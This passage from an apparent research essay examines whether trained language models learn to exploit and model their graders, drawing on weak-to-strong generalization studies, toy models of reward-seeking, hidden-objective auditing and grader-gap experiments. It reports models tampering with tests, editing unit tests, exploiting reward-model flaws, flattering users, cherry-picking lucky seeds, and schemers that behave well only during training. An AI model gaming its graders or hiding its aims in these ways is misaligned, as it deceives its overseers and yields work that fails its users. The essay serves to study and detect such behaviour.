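In nearly every setting the student outperformed its supervisor, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language benchmarks, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it ranged from about 0 with the smallest supervisors to over 0.4 when the two models were close in size. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer, using data from ChatGPT's training, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. This is the least encouraging result for the claim that a model of the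 evaluators is mostly a model of the task, because reward models predict preferences.

A student can outperform its supervisor even if it never saw the task done well in human writing during pretraining. Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment with image models pretrained only on unlabeled images. The supervisor was right on 56.6% of images, and a student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.415.

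The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. Their agreement with their supervisors was consistently high, and in many cases noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. For example, if a supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, and the student agrees with 90% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones, the student is right 66% of the time and shares 28 of its 34 percentage points of error with the supervisor. Not all 28 points are necessarily copying, because some questions are hard for both models, and the student might have missed them even after training on correct labels.

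Accuracy over the course of training is better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited data, simply fitting the labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of 0, which agrees with Yudkowsky's argument about the limit. The students scored above 0 because their training ended before that point.

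But larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn those errors. This one result goes against the prediction that more capable learners copy more.

Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. They trained it toward a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own current best guess, with up to 75% of the weight on the guess. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mostly because the student copied fewer errors. This method didn't help in every setting, and it can only work if the student's own guesses are good.

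### Equal accuracy, different errors

These comparisons varied model size. Burns and colleagues also held the supervisor's accuracy fixed and varied which labels were wrong, to isolate the effect of the errors themselves.

One experiment used the internal representation, a long list of numbers, that a language model computes for each question in a science quiz. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only the first part of the list. The student used the whole list, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly. It was barely more accurate than the supervisor and copied many of its errors. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

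They then combined the two, adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor was without the added errors. It had filtered out the random errors but not the patterned ones, just as a policy that predicts its grades responds to $b$ but not to $\varepsilon$.

On the language benchmarks, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" started with correct labels and flipped just enough of them to match a weak model's accuracy. One version flipped labels at random, another flipped those with the longest prompts, and others chose labels by how confident the strong model was. The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between versions. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned to copy them much faster than they learned the mistakes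 of a real weak model.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, such as "I think this is correct", followed by a question asking what the student thought. The labels were as accurate as before, but the student could now match them all by repeating the opinion. The average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002, with an uncertainty of 0.003. With the bonus for confidence, it dropped from about 0.8 to 0.046.

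Whether a student copies its evaluator's errors depends on how common the errors are and how easy they are to learn compared with the task. If a model can predict the errors more easily than the right answer, it can learn to imitate the evaluator even when most labels are correct. This is a reason not to rely too much on the more hopeful results. Burns and colleagues warn that their students may not have started out able to predict a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting people. Language models are trained on a great deal of text by people who hold common misconceptions, so human errors may be among the easiest for them to learn.

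### What later work changed

Later researchers have tried to explain when a student surpasses its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier theories in which this happens because the student is unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Other theories relate the gain to the misfit, which measures how far the student's predictions remain from the supervisor's labels after training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarizes them as

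$$\text{student error} \le \text{supervisor error} - (\text{misfit} - \epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a leftover term. A large disagreement with the supervisor is therefore good news if $\epsilon$ is small. But these theories often assume that the student is able to represent the correct answers, and they don't explain why a larger student usually helps.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which errors a student inherits in a simple mathematical setting. Their main case is a student that can represent only certain functions and learns whichever of these is closest to its labels. The supervisor's error then has two parts, one that the student can represent and one that it can't. The student inherits all of the first part and none of the second. Measured as average squared error,

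$$\text{student error} = A + \text{inherited part}$$

where $A$ is the error the student would make even with correct labels. It beats its supervisor when the part it filters out is larger than $A$.

Suppose the supervisor's error is 5, split into parts of 4 and 1, and $A$ is 2. A student that inherits only the smaller part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, and one that inherits only the larger part has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisor's. Li and Cai construct an example with these same totals, in which the supervisors are equally accurate in both cases. A developer needs some correct labels to tell which case applies, because no amount of unlabeled data is enough. In another of their examples, the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical in two cases, and only the correct answers differ. Training on one supervisor's labels reduces the error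 by 3 in one case and increases it by 1 in the other.

The theory covers only learners that respond linearly to their labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model. It also implies that a student that could represent everything would have an $A$ of 0 but inherit every error. Yet the larger students in Burns and colleagues' experiments copied fewer errors, so something besides a limit on what they could represent must have reduced the copying. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other proposed explanations, including stopping training early and penalizing complicated solutions, and questions whether the student needs any such advantage over its supervisor.

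More weak labels may not solve the problem either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, within its framework, a model trained on weak labels doesn't converge on the truth.

The largest practical improvement came from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents search for better training methods, using small open models as supervisor and student. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

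One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, models the supervisor's errors to remove them. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each kind of example and combines this with the strong model's prediction. Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is wrong 40% of the time on such examples, Bayes' rule gives A a 73% chance of being better. If it is wrong only 5% of the time, A's chance drops to 17%. The method trains the student on these corrected labels, then uses the student's predictions to improve the estimates. So knowledge of an evaluator's mistakes can help a learner avoid them, if the learner uses it for something other than matching the evaluator.

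The 0.97 probably overstates how well this would work in practice. The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR, which depends on those labels. They sometimes exploited this, for example by submitting runs with many random seeds and keeping the lucky ones. When Wen and colleagues applied the error-modeling method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect this was because they hadn't drawn out the model's own opinions well enough.

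### Imitation and reward put different pressure on a learner

Supervised imitation penalizes any departure from the evaluator's answer, even a harmless one. If a person estimates a distance as 10 meters and the model correctly says 10.4, imitation penalizes the difference, though a grader would probably accept both answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest training on approval, which penalizes an answer only when a person judges it clearly worse than an alternative, so an honest model is penalized only where people are confidently wrong.

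A supervised student also sees every mistake in its evaluator's labels, while a model in reinforcement learning encounters only the errors that its own answers trigger. *Article review discovering latent knowledge burns ye et al*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded answer, so a flawed reward doesn't by itself rule out a direct translator. The runs in which models never discovered a keyword that guaranteed a pass support this argument.

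Unlike a policy in reinforcement learning, a supervised student can't make its evaluator's errors more common, because its training examples are fixed.

Many systems face both pressures. When developers train a policy against a reward model, the reward model has already learned by imitation, the only step Burns and colleagues studied. Any patterned errors it copies become part of $b$ for the policy. A policy might never produce an arbitrary keyword, but a language model may well state a common human misconception without any search, and a rater who shares the misconception will reward it.

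## When a general model of the grader beats task-by-task habits

In the earlier worked example, a policy that modeled every flaw in its grader earned 2.5 points more than one that followed intent. But a policy could earn those points without any concept of a grader. Suppose there are 25 kinds of flaw, each worth a tenth of a point. One test suite lets a program skip a certain kind of test, another has no test with an empty input, and so on. A policy that learned a separate habit for each flaw would earn all 2.5 points.

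The two policies would behave differently on a 26th flaw that never came up in training. An evaluator-model policy could exploit it the first time it appeared, as long as something in the task revealed it. A model with 25 habits would ignore it until training happened to reinforce another habit. So we can infer from the size of the reward advantage that training favors exploiting flaws, but not whether the model will do this by habit or by modeling its grader.

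### The argument that training builds habits

The best-known case for habits is Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner points out that reward is an event in training that strengthens whatever computation led to it, so a model trained with reinforcement learning need not want reward. He imagines an AI that has been rewarded for dealing with trash and then considers pressing a button that would trigger reinforcement. Pressing the button would make the AI more likely to press it again, but the AI has no reason to want that, because training has only strengthened its thoughts about trash.

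Turner also uses drug addiction to argue that reward doesn't always become the goal. If it did, a learning algorithm could force you to become an addict. But you can decline a drug because you foresee what it would do to you, and a drug you never take can't reinforce anything. The small model that never wrote "python" also missed a guaranteed reward, though by chance rather than foresight.

Since 2022, language models have often hardcoded test answers and tampered with tests, which looks like evidence against Turner. He has replied that people use "reward hacking" both for finding an unintended solution to the task, such as hardcoding the expected outputs, and for targeting the reward signal itself, such as by rewriting the function that computes it. Almost all observed cases are unintended solutions. When Anthropic gradually nudged a Claude model toward modifying its own reward function,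 the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials, by Turner's count.

One reader questioned the distinction by raising the case of a model that had to minimize a program's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. It's hard to say whether that timer belongs to the task or to the reward. According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has also objected to the original thesis, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

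Turner has withdrawn his argument that a system's main goal would form early in training, before the system had learned anything about reward. Language models learn about reward and grading from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about the grader from the first step. Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

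His argument works best against the idea that a model values the reward signal for its own sake. An evaluator-model policy doesn't have to value reward in this way. A coding model might work out what the hidden tests will check and write its program to pass them, but have no tendency to press a button that triggers reward. But the argument does imply that a model must think about its grader at least occasionally before training can make it do so more often.

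### Selection among motives

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model (2025) describes training as a competition among "cognitive patterns", such as a drive to score well or a drive to please the user. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the actions it causes lead training to reinforce it.

Very different patterns can do equally well in this contest. A "fitness-seeker" aims at reward, or at whatever else gets it selected. A "schemer" wants long-term power and behaves well in training so that it will still have influence afterward. A "kludge" is a patchwork of drives toward things that happened to earn reward, such as passing test cases and flattering the user. If each is good enough at earning reward, they all behave identically in training, and they all hack when hacking pays. They would behave differently after deployment, where the drives of a kludge, for example, may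 no longer fit the situation. (The model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection on its goals, which may turn out to matter more than selection.)

A kludge needs a new piece for each new kind of task, while a fitness-seeker can use the same drive everywhere. This could give the fitness-seeker an advantage when training is diverse.

### A toy model of the competition

*Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, turns this intuition into equations. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which the model reasons about getting reward and those in which it doesn't. Let $p$ be the share of reward-seeking attempts, $S$ their average reward, and $L$ the average reward of the others. The model's expected reward is then

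$$R = p\,S + (1-p)\,L$$

The essay calls $L$ "local skill". It includes both honest competence and rote exploits, because neither requires thinking about the grader. The difference $S-L$ is the skill gap.

Training can change all three quantities. If it pushes each in the direction that raises $R$, their log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and likewise for $S$ and $L$) change at these rates:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(p) = p(1-p)(S-L)$$

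$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(S) = a_S\,p\,S(1-S) \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(L) = a_L\,(1-p)\,L(1-L)$$

In the first equation, reward-seeking spreads only while it earns more reward than the alternative. In the other two, each skill improves with practice at a speed set by its "learnability", $a_S$ or $a_L$.

Suppose a model starts out seeking reward in 1% of its attempts and relying on task-by-task habits in the rest. The reward-seeking attempts succeed 70% of the time, and the others succeed 50% of the time. Both skills are equally easy to learn, but the habits get 99% of the practice, so they soon reach 70% too. By then, reward-seeking has grown from 1% of attempts to less than 1.01%, and it starts to shrink as the habits become more successful.

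In a single environment (one type of training task), reward-seeking can still win if it starts with a large skill advantage and local skill improves slowly. It can also win without a head start if its own skill improves fast enough.

More environments change the outcome through transfer. If a model thinks about the grader more often in one environment, it may start to do so in others, and what it learns about predicting graders may carry over too. With $N$ identical environments and a fraction $c$ of each improvement carrying over to every other environment, learning speeds up by a factor of

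$$1 + (N-1)\,c$$

Local habits may have a $c$ close to 0, because knowing how to skip one kind of test doesn't help with another. Suppose local skill doesn't transfer at all, while reward-seeking and its skill transfer completely. With the numbers above, reward-seeking then wins once there are roughly 50 environments. If it starts at 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, it needs roughly 500 environments, because the outcome depends on the total practice it gets across all of them.

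The essay calls this threshold the critical diversity. In its simulations, the threshold also rises as the initial share falls, roughly along a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern held when the environments differed and transfer depended on how similar they were. But the essay rescaled those results to keep the simulations manageable, and it says only the slopes are meaningful. The figures of 50 and 500 are also illustrations and don't predict anything about a real training run.

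If the model is right, diverse training lets reward-seeking replace the narrow tricks that developers usually add variety to prevent. Højmark and colleagues also warn that broader training isn't enough to remove reward-seeking, because a competent reward-seeker may score just as well as a model aligned with the developer's intent.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Some evidence suggests that cheating learned in one setting transfers to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a small testbed where they could cheat, then gave them ordinary programming problems from HumanEval. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate of reward hacking there rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The cheating worked differently in the two settings, so the model wasn't just repeating one trick.

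Exploits can also spread between tasks that have less in common. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training didn't reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

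These results show that a tendency to exploit graders can spread, which a strict version of the habit account wouldn't predict. They don't show that the models were predicting their graders, because a general indifference to what the user wants could spread in the same way.

A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that the toy model leaves out the downsides of reward-seeking. Thinking about the grader takes effort and text, and as the worked example showed, even a small loss of task performance can cancel the advantage. The essay acknowledges that it ignores penalties for long reasoning. But learning a separate skill for every environment also takes effort, and the same reader suggested that if reward-seeking did work everywhere, it might win because it reaches the same performance with less effort.

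Another doubtful assumption is that getting better at the task doesn't improve a model's reward-seeking attempts. A model can't predict whether its code will pass without knowing how to program, which is the main point of the claim that the two policies hardly differ. The essay notes that if reward-seeking attempts also benefit from local skill, reward-seeking becomes easier to reach because it no longer lacks practice. The reader who raised costs drew the opposite conclusion, that a strategy whose success depends mostly on local skill may not be worth learning. Sharing skill both removes the handicap that reward-seeking had in the single-environment example and reduces the skill gap to whatever the model can gain from the grader's errors.

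The most important objection for the two policies is that plenty of legitimate reasoning also transfers. Arithmetic is useful in many environments, as the same reader pointed out, and it has nothing to do with seeking reward. A model can also work out what the user wants in every environment, just as it can work out what the grader will check. The toy model counts working out what the user wants as local skill, and its main result assumes that local skill barely transfers. So the result is better understood as showing that diversity favors general strategies over narrow ones. Whether the winning strategy focuses on the user or the grader depends on the grader's errors.

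### Which errors favor a model of the grader

If the grader's errors vary unpredictably from task to task, modeling the grader earns a policy little more reward than skill at the task does. A coding model might learn that 5% of its test suites contain a mistake, but if it can't predict which ones, its best option is still to write correct code.

If the grader makes the same error on every task, a model of the grader helps on every task, but so does a habit. In the experiments with the word "Certainly", for example, the models only had to learn to start their answers with that word.

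A model of the grader has its biggest advantage over habits when every task has a different flaw but the same reasoning finds all of them. Imagine 1,000 coding tasks, each with tests that leave out something different. One set has no negative inputs, and another doesn't check for missing files. A habit that exploits one gap may be useless on the other 999 tasks, while reading the tests and looking for what they miss works on all of them. Rajan's SWE-bench exploits were roughly like this.

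When the advantage is small, the model may need a long training run to act on it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how quickly a behavior spreads in GRPO training with an equation of the same form as the toy model's equation for $p$. In place of the skill gap, it uses $g$, the amount by which the behavior's rewards exceed those of the alternatives. If $g$ stays constant throughout training, halving its value doubles the time the behavior takes to reach half of all attempts. Starting at 0.1% of attempts instead of 1% makes that time about nine times as long. A rare tendency with a small advantage could therefore remain rare until training ends.

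Reflection AI fitted the equation's one constant on a single run. A related equation with the same constant then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, and the correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. The company also used measurements from before reinforcement learning to forecast whether particular misbehaviors would spread. The behaviors it describes suppressing this way were matters of style, such as unnecessary formatting. A general tendency to think about graders may be less predictable.

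Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows that the starting point can matter a lot even when one strategy has a large advantage. In one example, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and a hack always succeeds. A model that starts out equally likely to try either learns the hack, but if the hack starts out rare enough, the model learns honest work first and switches to the hack only after much more training. When the simulation used small random batches of attempts, as real training does, some runs that should have learned honest work first happened to try the hack early and learned it instead.

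### When the grader makes no useful errors

If the grader has no errors that a model could exploit, the evaluator-model policy and the intent-following policy earn the same reward, but training can still shift the balance between them.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, study a model that mixes fixed policies, where training changes only how often the model uses each one. They prove that policies with less than the maximum reward disappear in the long run. Among policies tied for the maximum, one that started out more common becomes ever more common relative to one that started out less common.

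Suppose a model follows intent in 10% of its attempts and predicts the grader in 5%. Both policies always succeed, and the other 85% of attempts always fail. Each success strengthens the policy that produced it, and the more common policy has more successes. When only about 1% of attempts still fail, the model follows intent in about 94% of its attempts and predicts the grader in about 4.5%. The ratio has gone from 2:1 to 21:1, although the grader scored both policies the same. The change then slows down, because a successful attempt is hardly better than average once nearly all attempts succeed.

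If the model had instead started with 10% predicting the grader and 5% following intent, the same perfect grader would have produced a model that nearly always predicts its grader. Geodesic finds that when the two motives start out equal, chance differences in the first few batches can determine which one takes over. It also shows that two runs can have identical success rates throughout training and then behave differently on tasks outside training, because one ended up with an aligned motive and the other with a misaligned one.

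An experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows how large that difference can be. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they are labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses if the label is B, while "Bob" does the opposite. At first, the model answered as each character about half the time. After reinforcement learning on questions with label A, it almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. Its accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero because training had selected a character that refuses them, even though the model could still answer them.

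The researchers built both characters into the model, so we don't learn from the experiment which motives a real model starts with. Those depend on its earlier training. A model trained mostly on examples of people helping each other may start out strongly inclined to follow intent. But Højmark and colleagues' measurements suggest that reward-seeking grew during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, which would be surprising if reward-seeking had only ever scored the same as a more common alternative.

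Ease of learning can also determine which of two equally accurate strategies a model adopts. In the toy model, two strategies that could both reach a perfect score may improve at different speeds, and the faster one can become dominant before the other catches up. Similarly, when the training data was perfect, ease of learning determined whether training produced the direct translator or the human simulator.

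### A model trained to act on its beliefs about graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately produced a model with a general drive to please its grader. They continued training Claude 3.5 Haiku on artificial documents about an invented Oxford study. According to these documents, the reward models that companies use in training have 52 strange flaws. For example, they supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and penalize answers that tell the user to see a doctor.

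The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws, first by having it imitate examples and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those flaws. To keep the other five out of this stage, they removed examples in which any of them could have applied and used a simulated reward model that didn't reward exploiting them.

The model also began to exploit the five held-out flaws. If it had learned only 47 separate habits, its behavior on other flaws should not have changed. With the documents alone, it exploited the flaws about as often as the original model did, so information about them wasn't enough to cause the change. The result was similar when the researchers held out two other sets of five flaws.

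A second test used flaws that weren't among the 52. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor some new feature, such as unnecessary blocks of code, and then asked it about a different article. The trained model sometimes added the feature to its answer. To check whether it was simply suggestible, the researchers also used articles that attributed preferences like these to other groups, such as mathematicians. The trained model was more likely to adopt a preference attributed to reward models, while the original model showed almost no such difference.

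So a language model can learn to act on its general beliefs about a grader and apply this to flaws it has never earned reward for exploiting. But the setup was close to ideal for learning this. The 52 flaws had almost nothing in common except that reward models supposedly liked or disliked the behavior, and the documents stated this connection explicitly. In the toy model's terms, there was a positive skill gap on many different tasks, and one idea covered all of them. The imitation stage also gave the model a high starting share of attempts that exploited the flaws.

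Marks and colleagues tested which of these ingredients were necessary by leaving some out. Without the imitation stage, the model still learned the general drive, although the examples in that stage helped it find the rewarded behavior. Without the documents, it was much less likely to exploit the held-out flaws or the new ones, even though the later stages rewarded the same 47 behaviors. So rewarding the model for exploiting 47 unrelated flaws mostly taught it those 47 behaviors, unless the documents had already taught it what the flaws had in common.

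This gives Turner some support, because reward alone produced little of the general drive. But ordinary models differ from the one without documents. The internet contains plenty of text about real graders, including discussion of how human raters and reward models tend to prefer long or flattering answers, and a model is trained on much of it before reinforcement learning starts. Its training data may also include parts of its tests or grading instructions. Ordinary training lacks a developer who sets out to reward dozens of known flaws, so whether a model learns to use this knowledge depends on how often its graders' actual mistakes reward doing so.

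## Testing which policy a model has when outputs match

Training can produce either policy, and the two may give the same output on nearly every task. A developer trying to tell which one a model has can't find out, even from a complete training record of prompts, answers and grades, whether the grader has been accepting wrong answers at all. Moya and colleagues, who derived the condition for hacks to crowd out correct answers, also prove this.

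### What a record of grades leaves open

The record they consider includes the model's weights, probabilities and gradients at every step, and anything a developer could calculate from them. It lacks only information about correctness beyond the grades. As before, they assume that the grader never rejects a correct answer, so the open question is which accepted answers are hacks.

Two training runs with the same starting model, prompts, grader and random choices produce identical records, even if every accepted answer is correct in the first run and some are hacks in the second. At the first step, the model writes the same answer in both runs, and the grader gives it the same grade because the grade depends only on the prompt and the answer. The algorithm then makes the same update, so both runs begin the second step with the same model. The same reasoning applies to every later step, however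 long training lasts.

An alarm that uses only the record therefore goes off in both runs or in neither. If the alarm is partly random, its chance of catching the hacks in the second run equals its chance of a false alarm in the first.

The same answer can be correct in one run and wrong in the other because correctness depends on what the task-giver wanted. For example, a function that always returns a single middle element of a list passes three tests with odd-length lists, whatever the user wanted for even-length lists. If the user wanted the average of the two middle numbers, the function is a hack, but if they wanted a number that appears in the list, it is correct.

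Knowing that some hacks exist doesn't help a monitor find them. Suppose 60 of 100 accepted answers are correct and 40 are hacks. If we swap the labels, so that the 60 are hacks and the 40 are correct, the record stays the same. A monitor's verdict on any answer is right under one labeling and wrong under the other, so its error rate is at least 50% under one of them.

The same swap shows that no training method is guaranteed to remove the hacks. An update that makes hacks rarer under the first labeling makes correct answers rarer under the second. The usual KL penalty doesn't solve this, because it limits how far the model moves from its starting point whether the model is getting better or worse.

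These limits on what a method can guarantee apply when any labeling that fits the grades might be the true one. Moya and colleagues note that knowledge of the task can rule some labelings out. A reviewer who sees the word "median" in the prompt and knows how to compute one can tell that the function is faulty. Many real monitors are language models that do this, but their knowledge comes from outside the grades, and they may miss some of the same errors as the grader.

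### What audits add

Another way to rule out labelings is to check some accepted answers against the truth, which Moya and colleagues call an audit. They use the results to correct the model during training. At each step, they compute a push away from the hacks that the audits found. They then remove any part of that push that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate is growing, and apply the rest. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so any probability that the correction takes from hacks must go to correct answers. Without the removal step, the push can make correct answers rarer too, because both kinds of answer depend on the same weights. This happened early in one of their simulations.

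In the digit-replacement task, only 2.2% of answers were correct after ordinary training. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the audits covered every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter. So partial audits can be useful. But the audits in this experiment were always right, and developers often rely on a flawed grader because they can't easily check the truth. Very sparse audits also make the estimated correction noisy, so it may fail to counteract the hacks.

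Audits can show that an answer is wrong, but not why the model gave it. A model with a rote habit and a model that predicts its grader may submit the same hack. If the grader had no exploitable errors in training, a model that predicts its grader may have submitted only correct work, so even a complete audit would find no wrong answers.

### Changing what the model believes

The two policies would still behave differently if the model believed its grader wanted something else. An intent-following policy ranks outputs by $\hat{T}$, and an evaluator-model policy ranks them by $\hat{T} + b$. If a developer could change the model's beliefs about its grader without changing its beliefs about anyone else, $b$ would change and $\hat{T}$ would not, so only the evaluator-model policy would have a reason to change its outputs. Højmark and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement.

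The easiest way to change a model's belief is to state the new fact in the prompt. This sometimes works. Stray metadata, for example, led an o3 checkpoint to give an even number when the user had asked for an odd one. But a capable model may recognize the statement as a test. In transcripts the researchers picked as illustrations, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another decided that the stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. A reward-seeker that suspects a test will do what it thinks the real evaluators want, which is usually the well-behaved option, so it looks just like a model that follows intent.

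Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's weights with synthetic document finetuning. They first described a fictional world in which some claim is true, for example that OpenAI's code graders give higher scores to a certain coding style. A language model extracted individual facts from this description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents, much as it had learned to predict ordinary text in its original training.

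The documents describe only what the grader rewards. They never show an AI model adopting the style, because the model being tested might simply imitate that behavior, and the experiment would then reveal nothing about its motives.

Most of the experiments used three Python style choices that have no right answer. A program can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with an explicit loop. It can put text in single or double quotes. It can catch errors and carry on, or stop at the first one. A model has little reason of its own to prefer either option, so a change in style is probably a response to somebody's supposed preference.

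### Why one belief isn't enough

If the documents convince a model that its grader rewards list comprehensions, the model may use more of them only because it infers that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, and it ruined their early experiments. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about a fictional European law that favored list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used list comprehensions to please them. Models trained to please other authorities reacted about as strongly, so the researchers couldn't tell from the size of the reaction whom a model was trying to please.

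The solution was to give the model, along with the documents about the grader, an equal quantity of documents about a rival authority that prefers the opposite style. The rival can be the worldwide community of AI coding assistant users, OpenAI's leadership, or European law, which serves as a control because a coding model has little reason to follow its preferences. If the documents state that users want loops, a model that switches to comprehensions can't be doing so because it believes users want them.

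The researchers then train a second copy of the same model with the preferences reversed. Write $G$ for the grader, $D$ for the rival, $f$ for a feature such as list comprehensions, and $\neg f$ for its opposite. The measure, which Højmark and colleagues call the grader gap, is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often $f$ appears in the code written by the copy that believes that the grader wants $f$ and that the rival wants the opposite, and the second is how often it appears in the other copy's code.

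For example, if the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the grader gap is 50 points. A model that sided with the rival would have a negative gap. If the documents only reminded both copies that comprehensions exist, both rates would rise by a similar amount, and subtracting one from the other would mostly cancel the increase.

A difference in percentages is misleading when a rate is close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move, so the researchers use the difference in log-odds for many comparisons. On this scale, a change from 50% to 60% is 0.41, while a change from 95% to 99% is 1.65 because it multiplies the odds by a much larger factor.

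A gap near zero is hard to interpret. The model might weigh the grader and the rival equally, ignore both, or fail to recall the documents while coding. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find a training recipe that changed behavior reliably, and they acknowledge that a null result on a new model could just mean the recipe failed.

### Tests on models with known aims

To test whether the grader gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues built three models with known aims. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The training examples came from tasks in which these aims conflicted, and didn't involve the coding styles used in the measurement.

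On short Python exercises, the method identified the right authority for all three models. For instance, the grader-pleasing model had an 81-point gap in the grader's favor when users were the rival authority and the feature was list comprehensions.

The results were worse on three longer evaluations. The models trained to please the grader and the leadership still favored their own authorities, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to that particular model rather than to the measurement, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and the user-pleasing model had learned its aim least well. Training it to please users still moved the gap in the users' direction on all four evaluations.

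That explanation is plausible, so a moderate gap in the grader's favor doesn't prove that a model mainly aims to please its grader. A change in the gap after training is better evidence than its absolute size, because any bias in the documents affects the measurements both before and after training.

Comparisons with users also call for caution because some versions of gpt-oss-120b reasoned that OpenAI's policies take priority over users' requests, and treated the grader as part of OpenAI. A model that sides with the grader for this reason is deferring to its developer. The comparison with OpenAI's leadership has less of this problem, because the documents state that the leadership wants the opposite of what the grader rewards.

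The second test used two models, based on the open models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. If learning to cheat makes a model more sensitive to its grader in general, the grader gap should rise.

On short Python exercises with list comprehensions as the feature, the average gap across the three rivals rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had become reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly. The gaps were also generally larger on the other evaluations, although the results for Kimi K2.5 were unclear on one of them.

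The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a habit of editing tests wouldn't make a model switch to list comprehensions. So at least the first model seems to have learned something more general than its original exploit. Anthropic's model with a hidden objective similarly began to exploit flaws it had only read about. But Redwood's models learned from ordinary rewards for passing tests, without documents that explained what different flaws had in common.

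### OpenAI's o3 during training

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 model. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they are evidence about what capability training does by itself, not about how the released o3 would have behaved.

For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones, whether the rival was users, the leadership or European law. Results for pairs without the grader, such as users against the leadership, changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had become more responsive to any authority in the documents, those results should have changed as well.

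The increase was clear on the short Python exercises but weak or uncertain on some longer tasks. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank. The researchers don't know why, though they suspect that the model recalled the documents less often in some of these settings.

They also tested a choice that matters more than quotation marks. New documents described situations where an AI can finish a task only by secretly breaking a rule. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other learned the reverse.

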